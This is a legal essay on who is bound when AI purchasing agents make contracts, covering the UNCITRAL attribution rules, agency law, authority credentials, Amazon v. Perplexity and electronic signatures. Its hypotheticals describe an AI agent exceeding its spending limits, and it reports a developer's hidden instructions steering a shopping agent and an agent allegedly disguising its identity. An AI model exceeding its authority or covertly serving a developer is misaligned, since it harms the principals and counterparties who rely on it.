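- Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
- An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to deny attribution.
- Other law determines what follows from attributing the action to that person.

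The second paragraph applies whether or not a contract exists, so it can make the click the firm's act before anyone asks whether the firm agreed to the supplier's clause on software orders. This avoids the circular argument the supplier faced when its only such clause was beneath the "I agree" button. Under the third paragraph, the click remains the firm's act even if the firm did not expect it. If the agent had ordered 5,000 chairs, that order would also have been the firm's act, though the firm might get relief under the law of mistake or under article 8, an optional provision on unexpected actions.

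Under Article 10, a party that breaks a rule of law does not escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. If a firm had to check every new supplier against a sanctions list, it could not excuse its failure by saying that its agent did the buying and had no such list. UNCITRAL first considered requiring whoever operates a system to make it comply with the law, but it applied the rule to the contracting parties instead because the operator may not be a party to the contract.

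The Model Law has no legal force until a state enacts it, and evidence from 2026 suggests that few states, if any, have done so. Kern had no case studies of national adoption to draw on. In May, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, still expected legislation to take time because legislatures had more pressing business. Neither work names a country that has enacted the Model Law. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) may offer another route because, according to the law journal CILJ, it also covers automated contracting.

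Businesses can already write such rules into their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are working with the European Law Institute (ELI), in collaboration with UNCITRAL, to draft terms for this purpose. The May text is a working draft that the ELI has not adopted. Under its attribution term, a party bears the legal effects of what its system does in the party's place. The term affects only the parties who agree to it. It offers four options for an "unexpected outcome", and the parties can define what counts as one.

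Suppose the firm and the supplier had signed such an agreement in advance, with a limit of 400 chairs for any automated order. The order for 500 is then unexpected under one of the draft's definitions, because it falls outside the parameters in the contract. Under the simplest option, the firm is not bound. Under another, the firm can object promptly that it could not reasonably have expected the order, but the supplier has to agree, which is unlikely when the lorry is already half loaded. A third option frees the firm but requires it to give prompt notice that it does not want to be bound, and the draft leaves open what happens if the firm stays silent. The remaining option adds that the firm is bound if it does not give prompt notice.

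### Who uses an agent that others built and host

Suppose the firm rents its AI agent from a software company and runs it on someone else's online marketplace. The phrase "person operating or programing the machine" in the UETA comment could refer to either the firm or the software company. Under the Model Law, the question is who "uses the system for that purpose".

UNCITRAL wrote article 7 with this arrangement in mind. In its earlier texts, it assumed that one or both parties programmed or operated the system, but in the 2024 text it assumes that they may be using someone else's system and have little control over it. The action belongs to the person with the strongest link to it, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. The guide lists five factors that may be relevant, which might apply to the chairs as follows.

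| Factor | The firm | The software company | The marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying the system | Set the agent to find seats | Rents it out | Hosts it |
| Control over the system and the action | Chose the goal and the budget | Trained the agent and can update it | Limits what agents can do on the site |
| Benefit from the action | Gets the chairs | Gets its usual rent | Gets a commission |
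| Nature and purpose of the contract | Has a hall to furnish | Has no use for chairs | Has no use for chairs |
| Trade usage and past practice | Has paid for earlier orders | Has never paid for one | Passes payments on |

Only control gives any reason to attribute the click to anyone other than the firm. The software company and the marketplace also use the agent in a loose sense, but only to earn rent and commission. The firm alone uses it to buy chairs, so the click is the firm's under the words "for that purpose". The firm may still have a claim against the software company if the agent was badly made, because the Model Law does not govern relations between user and provider.

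Companies already offer such services. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes Amazon's "Buy For Me", in which an AI system sends a customer's payment and address details to another merchant. Amazon's software does the buying, but the customer started it for that purchase, pays and receives the goods. Under UNCITRAL's factors, the customer is the buyer. Providers also use contract terms to make users responsible for purchases, though a court might refuse to enforce a term that shifts all responsibility to them. Such a term cannot determine who the merchant's contract is with, because the merchant never agreed to it.

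The case is harder if the marketplace has programmed every agent on its site to add delivery insurance to large orders, and the firm's agent buys a £900 policy. The marketplace controlled this action, and perhaps profited from it most. The guide supports a broad reading of "that purpose", since the user need not be aware of the individual operations that follow from using the system. On that reading, the firm used the agent to place orders, and the policy was an order, so buying it was the firm's act. The firm's complaint would then be against the marketplace or under the law of mistake. One could argue instead that the firm used the agent only to buy chairs, but a reading that narrow would exclude any unwelcome purchase, and the paragraph on unexpected outcomes would never apply. A court that gave more weight to control could still reasonably decide that the purchase was not the firm's act.

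Sometimes one system acts for both sides, as when a marketplace's software makes offers for sellers and accepts them for buyers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner suggest attributing to each party the kinds of action it would otherwise have taken itself, so the offer would be the seller's and the acceptance the buyer's.

A person may also use a system on someone else's behalf. If the purchasing manager orders the chairs through a personal subscription to an AI agent, the click may be the manager's act under article 7. The law of agency, which UNCITRAL did not change, then determines whether the click binds the firm.

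### Where the intention comes from

Attribution makes the click the firm's act, but contract law may also require the firm to have intended or known something. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's intention from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because the legal requirements and the situations vary so much. Judges or legislatures could rely on the decision to deploy the agent, rely on how its conduct appears to others, or treat the agent itself as a legal person.

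The UETA comment takes the first course by tracing intention to the programming and use of the machine. According to Kern, the prevailing opinion in Germany is similarly that the user's will covers everything the system does, because commissioning it shows a general intention to act and to make contracts. This answer is attractive because it relies on an intention that somebody really had. The manager did want the firm to buy seats, and chose to let software do it, much as people bind themselves in advance by setting up a standing order at a bank.

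It works best for the software that the UETA drafters knew. When a program reorders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes, whoever set the threshold has in effect already decided on each order. The conference firm's manager decided only that the hall needed seats. If that general intention covers the supplier's price and terms, it seems to cover 5,000 chairs, or a grand piano for the new hall, as well. "The manager intended it" then means little more than that the firm must bear the risk. That may be a sensible rule, but it needs a justification other than what the manager had in mind.

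Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that the law does not need them to. It has long handled such cases either by ascribing an intention to someone regardless of what they actually intended, or by measuring their conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin want to apply both methods to AI. They think courts should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people and companies that use it to objective standards. A principal whose AI agent makes a contract could not then object that they did not know what the agent was doing.

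Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that tests of actual intention protect human liberty, and that software has no liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to prove that the defendant understood that his messages were threatening, since people might otherwise censor themselves. Software does not censor itself out of fear. Ayres and Balkin also think that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

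Another advantage of this answer is that courts already use it for contracts. A supplier who receives "We accept" from a human buyer can't see that buyer's intention either, and the law goes by what a reasonable person would take the message to mean. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-502.6. Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) applies an outward test directly to software in computer information transactions, such as software licences. Electronic agents form a contract if their operations "under the circumstances indicate acceptance of an offer", though a court can grant relief for fraud or electronic mistake.

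But we can use appearances to interpret an act only once we know whose act it is. An email from a thief looks exactly like one from the firm, so the objective test cannot replace rule 1a. It is also less clear what a reasonable supplier would infer on learning that no human had seen the terms, and if the supplier's side is software too, no person was there to infer anything. Ayres and Balkin's essay is mostly about liability for harm, which they apply to defamation and copyright. Their case for making a firm pay for the damage its software does is stronger than their brief case for holding it to a bargain. Even so, the objective test requires proving less than the search for a manager's intention does, and it seems the better fit of the two for an agent that chooses its own terms.

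The most radical answer is to make the AI agent a legal person, which could hold rights and duties. Nobody would then have to pretend that the manager had agreed to terms that only the software had processed. Legal personhood might also help when no deployer can be found. If an agent keeps trading after the company that launched it has dissolved, a supplier could at least claim against any money the agent held.

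Legislatures have mostly moved against legal personhood for AI. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, and Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood. Neither measure prevents software from forming contracts as an electronic agent, because UETA attributes those contracts to a person. The United Arab Emirates is an exception, since Kern reads its 2023 law on trading by modern technological means as giving such technology legal capacity. The business owner is still accountable and liable for what the technology does, so in practice the result is close to ordinary attribution.

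Defenders of legal personhood for AI often point out that companies are legal persons without being human. Shruti Rajagopalan replies in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have operated through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents are the reverse, with practical agency but no legal status, and sometimes they have no identifiable human in charge, which personhood would not change. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and they hold that attribution can serve the practical purposes of personhood without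 its "normative freight".

Giving an AI agent legal personality would not supply the missing intention. Courts find a company's intentions in the people who run it, but they would have to judge an AI agent's intentions by appearances, which Ayres and Balkin propose doing without any change of status. The supplier might also have a contract with an AI agent that owns nothing, unless another rule gave the agent the power to bind the firm using it.

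## Delegated authority and its limits

The power to bind somebody else usually comes from the law of agency. When the conference firm hires a human buyer, the buyer becomes its legal agent, and contracts the buyer makes for the firm bind the firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the standard definition of agency as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and outsiders.

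### A power to give powers

When the firm accepts an offer, it uses a first-order power, because the acceptance changes what the firm and the supplier owe each other. When it appoints a buyer, nothing changes that day between the firm and any supplier. The appointment changes who can bring about such changes later, so the firm has used a second-order power. In Jones and Sergot's notation, loosely used, with j for the firm and i for the buyer, an appointment puts one arrow inside another:

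Eⱼ appoint i ⇒ₛ (Eᵢ accept ⇒ₛ Eⱼ accept)

The outer arrow represents a rule of the general law, under which appointing someone counts as creating a new count-as rule. The inner arrow represents that new rule, which the firm created by making the appointment.

A firm that authorises a buyer to accept offers on its behalf can still accept them itself. It can't delegate a power it lacks, so a firm that has already sold its old hall can't authorise a buyer to sell the hall again. Authority to accept offers doesn't include authority to appoint others, so a buyer who wants to pass the job to an assistant generally needs the firm's permission.

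AI agents often delegate tasks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that helps someone choose a restaurant and has a sub-agent collect the reviews. No contract depends on that delegation. But if the sub-agent placed orders, a supplier who wanted to hold the person to them would need either a grant of authority that covered the sub-agent or a rule that treated all the software as one tool.

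In *Normative Autonomy and Normative Co-ordination* (2004), Gelati, Rotolo, Sartor and Governatori built a logic of such grants. They start from "declarative power", the capacity to create duties, permissions or powers for others simply by proclaiming them. A principal can use it to put someone in either of two positions. Representation is the capacity to act in the principal's name, and mandate is the duty to act as the principal has asked. In the notation of this reference, for an act A that falls within the grant:

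- Representation: (Eᵢ A in j's name) ⇒ₛ Eⱼ A
- Mandate: it is obligatory that Eᵢ A

A rule that gives an agent the power to act for someone is a count-as rule, because it makes the agent's act count as that person's. A rule that gives the agent a duty is a regulative rule, and neither kind follows from the other. An estate agent typically has a duty to look for buyers but no power to sell the house, while a friend who holds a power of attorney may have the power to sell it but no duty to do anything. Suppose a firm's human buyer has both a power and a duty to buy chairs. If the manager sets a limit of £40 a chair and the buyer agrees to £60, the buyer has broken the mandate, but the firm may still owe the supplier £60 a chair and have to recover the difference from the buyer.

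In 1866 the German jurist Paul Laband argued for separating an agent's power to bind the principal from the agent's duties to the principal, and German law has kept them separate since. The common law mixes the two. Its "actual authority" comes from the principal's instructions to the agent, so an instruction to stay under £40 both creates a duty and limits the power. Under "apparent authority", the agent can often still bind the principal to outsiders who relied on what the principal led them to believe.

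An AI agent is harder to fit into mandate than into representation. Mandate requires someone who can owe a duty, and a firm can't sue its software. Representation seems to require only that the agent act. There is a historical precedent for representation without mandate. A Roman slave was not a legal person and could not owe his master a legally enforceable duty, but a master who put a slave in charge of a shop was liable on the contracts the slave made in running it.

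### Whether an AI agent can be a legal agent

The most influential statement of the American common law of agency, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, defends the same position for AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026).

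*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) sets out DeMott's premises. Agency is a continuing relationship between two persons, to which both consent. The agent is a fiduciary, meaning it must put the principal's interests first, and it stays under the principal's control. It is also liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders, so it must have assets of its own. AI agents are not persons, however capable they become, unless a legislature decides they are. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and how independently it works makes no legal difference.

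This is hard to fault as a reading of the common-law definition, but most of the premises concern mandate, the relationship between principal and agent. Consent, loyalty and liability explain why a principal can trust an agent and sue it afterwards, but a supplier needs none of them to hold the firm to an order. Someone could accept every premise and still want the law to give software the power to bind its user, under a name other than agency.

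DeMott argues that borrowing pieces of agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning. One of those specifics is imputed knowledge, under which the law treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows if the facts are material to the agent's duties. Suppose the firm's AI agent processed ten thousand web pages while looking for chairs, and one of them included a report that the supplier's chairs had failed a fire test. If the software were a legal agent, the firm might count as having known. DeMott thinks the doctrine could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more wary because courts developed it for human knowledge, and it is hard to extract what a neural network has stored in its weights.

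Samir Chopra and Laurence White took the opposite side in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They start from the function of agency law in commerce and think software can serve as the agent. The common law does not require agents to be able to contract for themselves, since a minor can bind an adult principal. Agency law also gives users a limit that the tool view lacks, because a principal answers only for what its agent does within its authority. According to Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Chopra and White also conclude that the law will eventually have to accept legal personhood for software as it becomes more independent. DeMott could reply that the minor is at least a person. That is correct, but it does not answer the argument about limits, which is the stronger of the two.

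Desai and Riedl deny that software is a legal agent. They credit DeMott with the distinction between a tool, which adds to what we can do, and a legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality. They fear that giving software personhood would shield companies from liability, and they cite Air Canada, which unsuccessfully suggested to a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

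Some researchers use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as how to set an agent's authority, how to stop it from exceeding that authority, and what outsiders can know about it. They find that computer science already has good ways to restrict software but has nothing that corresponds to an agent's duty of loyalty. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives an example. A developer can use hidden instructions to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. A human buyer who secretly took such payments would betray the principal. When software does this, the firm using it has to look for a duty that the developer owed, and may find only a subscription agreement.

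Kolt suggests reconciling the views by treating agency as a continuum, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as software becomes more autonomous. That may describe the problem fairly, but it would not help a supplier who has to decide quickly whether to ship an order for chairs, because nobody has a measure of autonomy that a court could apply to the order.

### A $20,000 order under a $5,000 limit

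The dispute matters most when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the conference firm opens a hall in Chicago and tells its AI agent to buy stage lights for at most $5,000. The agent accepts an American seller's offer of a set for $20,000. Nobody has told the seller about the limit.

Actual authority depends on what the firm told the agent, including what its words implied. In the 2025 version of their article, Desai and Riedl give an example in which a human agent with an urgent task and no directions chooses an expensive FedEx service. The agent probably had implied authority to do so. The firm, by contrast, told its agent to spend "at most $5,000", so the agent had no actual authority, express or implied, to spend $20,000. It also had no authority for a quarter of the deal, because the seller offered the lights as one set at one price.

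Under the Restatement, an agent also has actual authority only if it reasonably believes that the principal has consented. For human agents, this distinguishes a sensible misreading from disobedience. If the manager had written "lights, max $5,000 each", a buyer who bought four could reasonably have believed that the firm consented to spending $20,000. Software may not believe anything, but a court could ask what a competent buyer would have understood from the same message. This would change the test only slightly, because the belief already had to be reasonable.

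Apparent authority requires that the seller reasonably believed the agent could spend $20,000 because of something the firm said or did. A message from the agent saying "I am cleared to spend $50,000" is not enough, because an agent can't create its own authority. If the firm had paid for three earlier orders of this size from the same agent, the seller would have a good case, and the firm's private limit would not defeat it. A seller who knows only that the order came from the firm's purchasing account has a weaker case, though a stronger one than a seller who relied only on the agent's message. The firm provided the account, but people use such accounts for small purchases like paper clips as well as large ones like stage lights.

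DeMott thinks apparent authority could serve as an "anchor point" for liability even though software is not a legal agent. Mik disagrees, because the doctrine assumes someone dealing with an agent sees a separate principal behind it. Mik doubts that anyone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software works in the background, or if the other side is also an AI agent.

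This objection applies to the stage lights if the seller simply received an email in the firm's name. It applies less well if the message began "I am an AI purchasing agent acting for the firm". Either way, the seller doesn't lose if Mik is right, because Mik also argues that if the software is a tool, its user is liable without any doctrine of appearances.

Treating software as a tool is often harsher on the firm than treating it as a legal agent. Under the attribution statutes, an order the software places is the firm's act, and a limit known only inside the firm is not part of what the firm communicated.

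| What happened | If the AI agent is a tool | If it could be a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm had paid for similar orders from the agent | The firm owes $20,000 | The firm owes $20,000, by apparent authority |
| The seller had only the agent's own word | The firm probably owes $20,000, unless the law of mistake helps it | The firm owes nothing |
| The firm had told the seller about the limit | The firm probably owes nothing, because the seller could not reasonably read the order as an acceptance | The firm owes nothing |
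| The firm learned all the facts and installed the lights | The firm owes $20,000, at the latest from its own conduct | The firm owes $20,000, by ratification |

The two views differ only on the second row. If the agent were human, the seller could sue the agent for claiming an authority it did not have. An AI agent has no money, so the seller would bear the whole loss. This favours the tool view, since the firm chose the agent and could have given it a payment card with a $5,000 limit. But the seller could also have asked the firm before shipping $20,000 of equipment to a stranger.

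Ratification, in the last row, lets a principal adopt an act that it had not authorised. The law then counts the act as authorised from the start. The firm can ratify without any particular words, for example by installing the lights. Under the Restatement, it must know the material facts and take the whole contract or none of it, so it can't keep $5,000 worth of lights and refuse the rest. It also can't ratify once the seller has withdrawn.

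Strictly, a principal can ratify only what somebody did as its agent or while claiming to be its agent. If software can't legally be an agent, a firm whose software ordered lights without authority has nothing to ratify. A court could still find that the firm made a contract by using the lights, but that contract would date from the installation rather than the order. The date would matter if, for example, the seller had raised its price in between.

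Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive used AI tools to set up its shop, write its advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honoured them. The company may have been adopting bargains it could have refused, or it may already have owed the goods at those prices. Its customers paid the same either way, so businesses may not care which explanation is right.

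### Showing authority in software

Much of this guesswork would disappear if the seller could see the limit before selling. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show it by extending the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user issues the AI agent a signed credential that identifies them both and states what the agent may do, and the seller's software checks it automatically. South and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for apparent authority, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on appearances. They also compare the chain of credentials to an agreed security procedure, which counts as evidence of attribution under UETA.

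A valid credential proves that whoever controlled a cryptographic key approved specific permissions for a specific piece of software, and that nobody has altered them since, but not that this person was entitled to spend the firm's money. If a technician with no authority to buy anything issues a credential to spend $20,000, the signature is still genuine, and the seller has to rely on what the firm led it to believe about the technician.

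A credential also does not prove that the agent did what the user meant. If it permits "stage lights, at most $5,000" and the agent places four orders of $5,000 each, every order passes the check unless the system keeps a running total.

Credentials partly address Mik's doubt about what customers perceive. If a seller's system reads the credential "this software acts for this firm, up to $5,000", the seller has been shown the software, the firm and the limit, and can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend $20,000. Mik's doubt is therefore partly about how companies have designed these dealings so far.

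Payment companies need only proof that a customer approved a payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. In the original design, a customer who will be absent at the time of purchase signs an "intent mandate" in advance, which describes the purchase and its limits. A customer who is present signs a "cart mandate" for specific goods at a specific price.

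With an intent mandate for up to $5,000, the payment for the lights should fail. With a cart mandate, somebody at the firm would have had to sign for $20,000. The cart mandate is better evidence that the customer wanted these goods, because nobody has to infer it from a general description, but it can't prove that the person who signed had read it. With an intent mandate, people can still dispute whether the goods fit the description. If the agent spends $4,900 on lights that don't fit the hall's sockets, the record shows that the price was within the limit but doesn't settle who should bear the loss.

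Desai and Riedl put more weight on controls that make misconduct impossible. An AI agent acts on other systems through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and an API can reject a request. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining human agents. This is plausible for card payments, since a card with a $5,000 limit can't be used for a $20,000 payment. But the limit doesn't change any power the agent has to bind the firm. The agent can still email "We accept" to a seller that gives its customers 30 days to pay.

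### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Unlike the sellers in these examples, Amazon did not want business from Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity launched in July 2025. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. It takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

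Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' password-protected accounts and sent the same browser identification as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. On 31 October it sent a formal demand to stop, and on 4 November it sued.

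In court, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian statute. It did not ask the court to declare any purchase invalid.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that generated messages on Facebook as part of a promotion its users joined. The company continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the appeal court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. By this reasoning, an AI agent needs permission from both the user and the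 platform.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, put it on hold within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and set it aside on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) decided the appeal on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers, so the panel did not have to decide what authorisation requires.

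Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone regarding Apple as the shopper. It added that Comet's Assistant has no intent apart from what its user directs. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a browser and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its autonomous acts should count as Perplexity's.

The panel sided with Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left either Perplexity or the user as the one who accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's system. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures*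 did not settle the point, because the court there had assumed without discussion that the company had gained access.

Smith also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were a hacker, the customers who asked the Assistant to shop might be its accomplices, and the panel doubted that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution.

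The ruling covers only Amazon's likelihood of success, not the final outcome, and only "access" under the two statutes on the facts then before the court. The panel left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether it could ever control the Assistant closely enough to be accessing Amazon's servers itself. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

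The panel in effect applied a rule of attribution like rule 1a, under which the AI agent's acts count as the user's. But it relied heavily on the route the data took, which is a poor guide to who is buying. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes working out which person gained access as the challenging part. It gives the example of a user who tells the agent to buy toilet paper on Amazon. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, those servers would communicate with Amazon's, and a court might well decide that Perplexity had gained access. The user would still be the one buying toilet paper. The same software activity could then be Perplexity's act under the hacking statute and the user's act under contract law.

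In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says the Ninth Circuit's opinion gives courts reason to examine exactly what providers do to help their users, and that a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" counts as the one who acted. He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive defences.

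### A user's permission and a platform's refusal

Judge Chesney concluded that a user's permission does not suffice when the platform has refused. The Ninth Circuit removed the basis for that conclusion without deciding whether the user's permission is enough. It said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Customers who send the Assistant into their Amazon accounts may therefore be breaching their contract, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could even bring hacking claims against them. The ruling shifts Amazon's conflict from another company to its own customers, whom it may be reluctant to sue.

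Pattison and colleagues argue that a user's permission should ordinarily be enough for an AI agent to use a service on the user's behalf. Under their principle of delegation, anyone entitled to use a service should be able to use it through an AI agent they have authorised. They reason that the agent claims no entitlement of its own and is only a means of exercising one the user already has.

This is correct about delegation, but it doesn't establish how far the user's entitlement goes. A gym membership entitles the member to swim, but usually not to send a friend instead. Similarly, Amazon's terms may entitle customers to do their own shopping, or to use certain kinds of software for it, and customers can't delegate more than that. Pattison and colleagues have a stronger case on the policy question of whether platforms should be allowed to write such narrow terms. They argue that AI agents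 could make it easier to switch between services and give ordinary people the kind of help that the rich get from brokers and personal assistants, but that platforms have almost unlimited discretion to shut the agents out.

They would let a platform restrict agents to prevent concrete harms, if it used the least restrictive means, and would require agents to declare their purpose and whom they act for. If Amazon's allegation about the Chrome identification is true, Comet would have failed the requirement to declare these things. Goldman, who is less sure of the right policy, grants that website owners need some power to exclude to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

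Even a valid ban on AI agents does not by itself undo a purchase that one makes. Suppose the Assistant breaches Amazon's terms by ordering toilet paper from a customer's account, and Amazon accepts the order and ships it. The customer could hardly refuse to pay because of the ban, and Amazon would struggle to argue that it had sold nothing. The ban is a regulative rule about how customers may shop. To make it a condition of sale, Amazon would have to add a term under which an order from an undeclared AI agent does not count as an order. Customers who regretted a purchase could then try to get out of it by saying that their software had made it.

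## When an AI agent's mark is a signature

A missing signature can also let someone out of a purchase they regret. It would not help the conference firm with the chairs, because English law lets people buy chairs by email or phone without signing anything. But under the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, a contract to sell land must be in writing, and each party must sign it or have someone sign on their behalf.

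Suppose the firm also needs a strip of land beside its new hall so that lorries can turn, and its AI agent agrees by email to buy one for £20,000. If nothing in the agent's emails counts as the firm's signature, there is no contract. In Saskatchewan, by contrast, an unsigned contract for goods worth $50 or more still exists, but people generally can't sue on it.

### The two functions of a signature

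Courts have long accepted signatures other than the handwritten name most people think of, including crosses, initials, pseudonyms and rubber stamps, and in 1935 an English judge accepted a thumbprint on a will. But a handwritten name is not a signature if the writer was only trying out a new pen. Two Canadian appeal judges, Leurer and Barrington-Foote (2024), reviewed this history in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* because they had to decide whether a farmer had signed a contract with an emoji.

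Chief Justice Leurer concluded from the older cases that a signature identifies the signer and shows that they approve the document's contents. The corresponding count-as rule is that a mark is someone's signature on a document if it identifies them and they made or adopted it to sign that document.

The American definition is similar. Under UETA, an electronic signature is an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that goes with a record and is "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign the record". Proskauer notes that clicking "I Agree" can qualify. UETA treats companies as persons, so the conference firm can sign as itself. Its AI agent is not a person and can't have its own signature, but a person can sign with a mark that something else produced because the definition includes "adopted".

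This definition does not specify what counts as intending to sign. Saskatchewan's statute on electronic documents has much the same wording, and Leurer concluded that the statute leaves this question to the older law on paper signatures.

Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature, which is data that the signatory uses to sign. A legal person, such as a company, applies an electronic seal instead, which is data that shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has changed it since. The definition of a seal contains nothing about signing or intent.

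An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so under these rules its mark has to be somebody else's. A seal fits an agent more easily than a signature does, because the agent can apply the firm's seal as an invoicing program does, without anyone at the firm having to think about the document. But a seal is weaker evidence of agreement, since a firm might seal its brochures as well as its contracts. eIDAS leaves other law to determine when a contract is valid.

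In the EU, an AI agent's mark is an electronic signature only if a particular human used it to sign. The stricter "advanced" type also requires a signing key that this person can keep under their sole control, whereas the matching rule for seals requires only control. A manager who gives the agent her personal signing key may no longer meet the sole-control requirement.

### An automatic email footer

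The English case most like the one about the strip of land concerned a boat landing on Windermere. In March 2018 David Tear, the owner's solicitor, emailed the neighbours' solicitor to confirm that his client would sell them the landing for £175,000 and settle a dispute over a right of way. He typed "Many thanks", and Outlook added his name, job title and firm underneath. A tribunal cancelled its hearing of the dispute because of the deal. The owner then tried to withdraw, and by the trial her only argument was that Tear had not signed.

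Judge Pearce (2019), in *Neocleous & Anor v Rees*, held that Tear had signed the email, and ordered the sale to go ahead. The test was whether Tear's name was there with "authenticating intent". Pearce accepted that Tear had done nothing to add his name to this particular email, and perhaps had not intended to add it. But someone had previously set Outlook to add his details to outgoing emails. Tear knew that his name would appear, and by typing "Many thanks" he relied on the footer to complete his sign-off.

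Pearce also reasoned that an email's recipient can't tell an automatically added name from a typed one, and can assume that somebody decided to include it. If courts had to investigate what each sender was thinking, they would bring back the uncertainty the 1989 Act was supposed to remove.

Outlook automated only the mark, though. Tear wrote the email, knew its terms and had his client's instructions to accept. If the conference firm's AI agent writes the whole email, the footer still results from somebody's decision, but perhaps no human knows that the email exists. Pearce's reasoning about the recipient would still help a landowner who believes that a person wrote to her. It would help her less if the email began "I am an AI purchasing agent", because she would have reason to doubt that anyone at the firm knew whose name was at the bottom.

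A name that is added automatically is not always a signature. In a 2006 English case that Leurer discusses, a man's email address appeared in the header of an email sent on his instructions, and the judge held that it was not a signature because it was there only incidentally. Critics reply that the address is there to identify the sender. It does identify the sender, but it appears on every email, including those that reject an offer, so it is poor evidence of approval.

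### A thumbs-up emoji

In March 2021 a grain buyer for South West Terminal spoke by phone to the Canadian farmer, Chris Achter, then texted him a photograph of the front page of a contract for 87 tonnes of flax, with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up. His crop failed, and by the end of November, when delivery was due, the price had risen from $17 to $41 a bushel. The trial judge ordered his company to pay $82,200.21.

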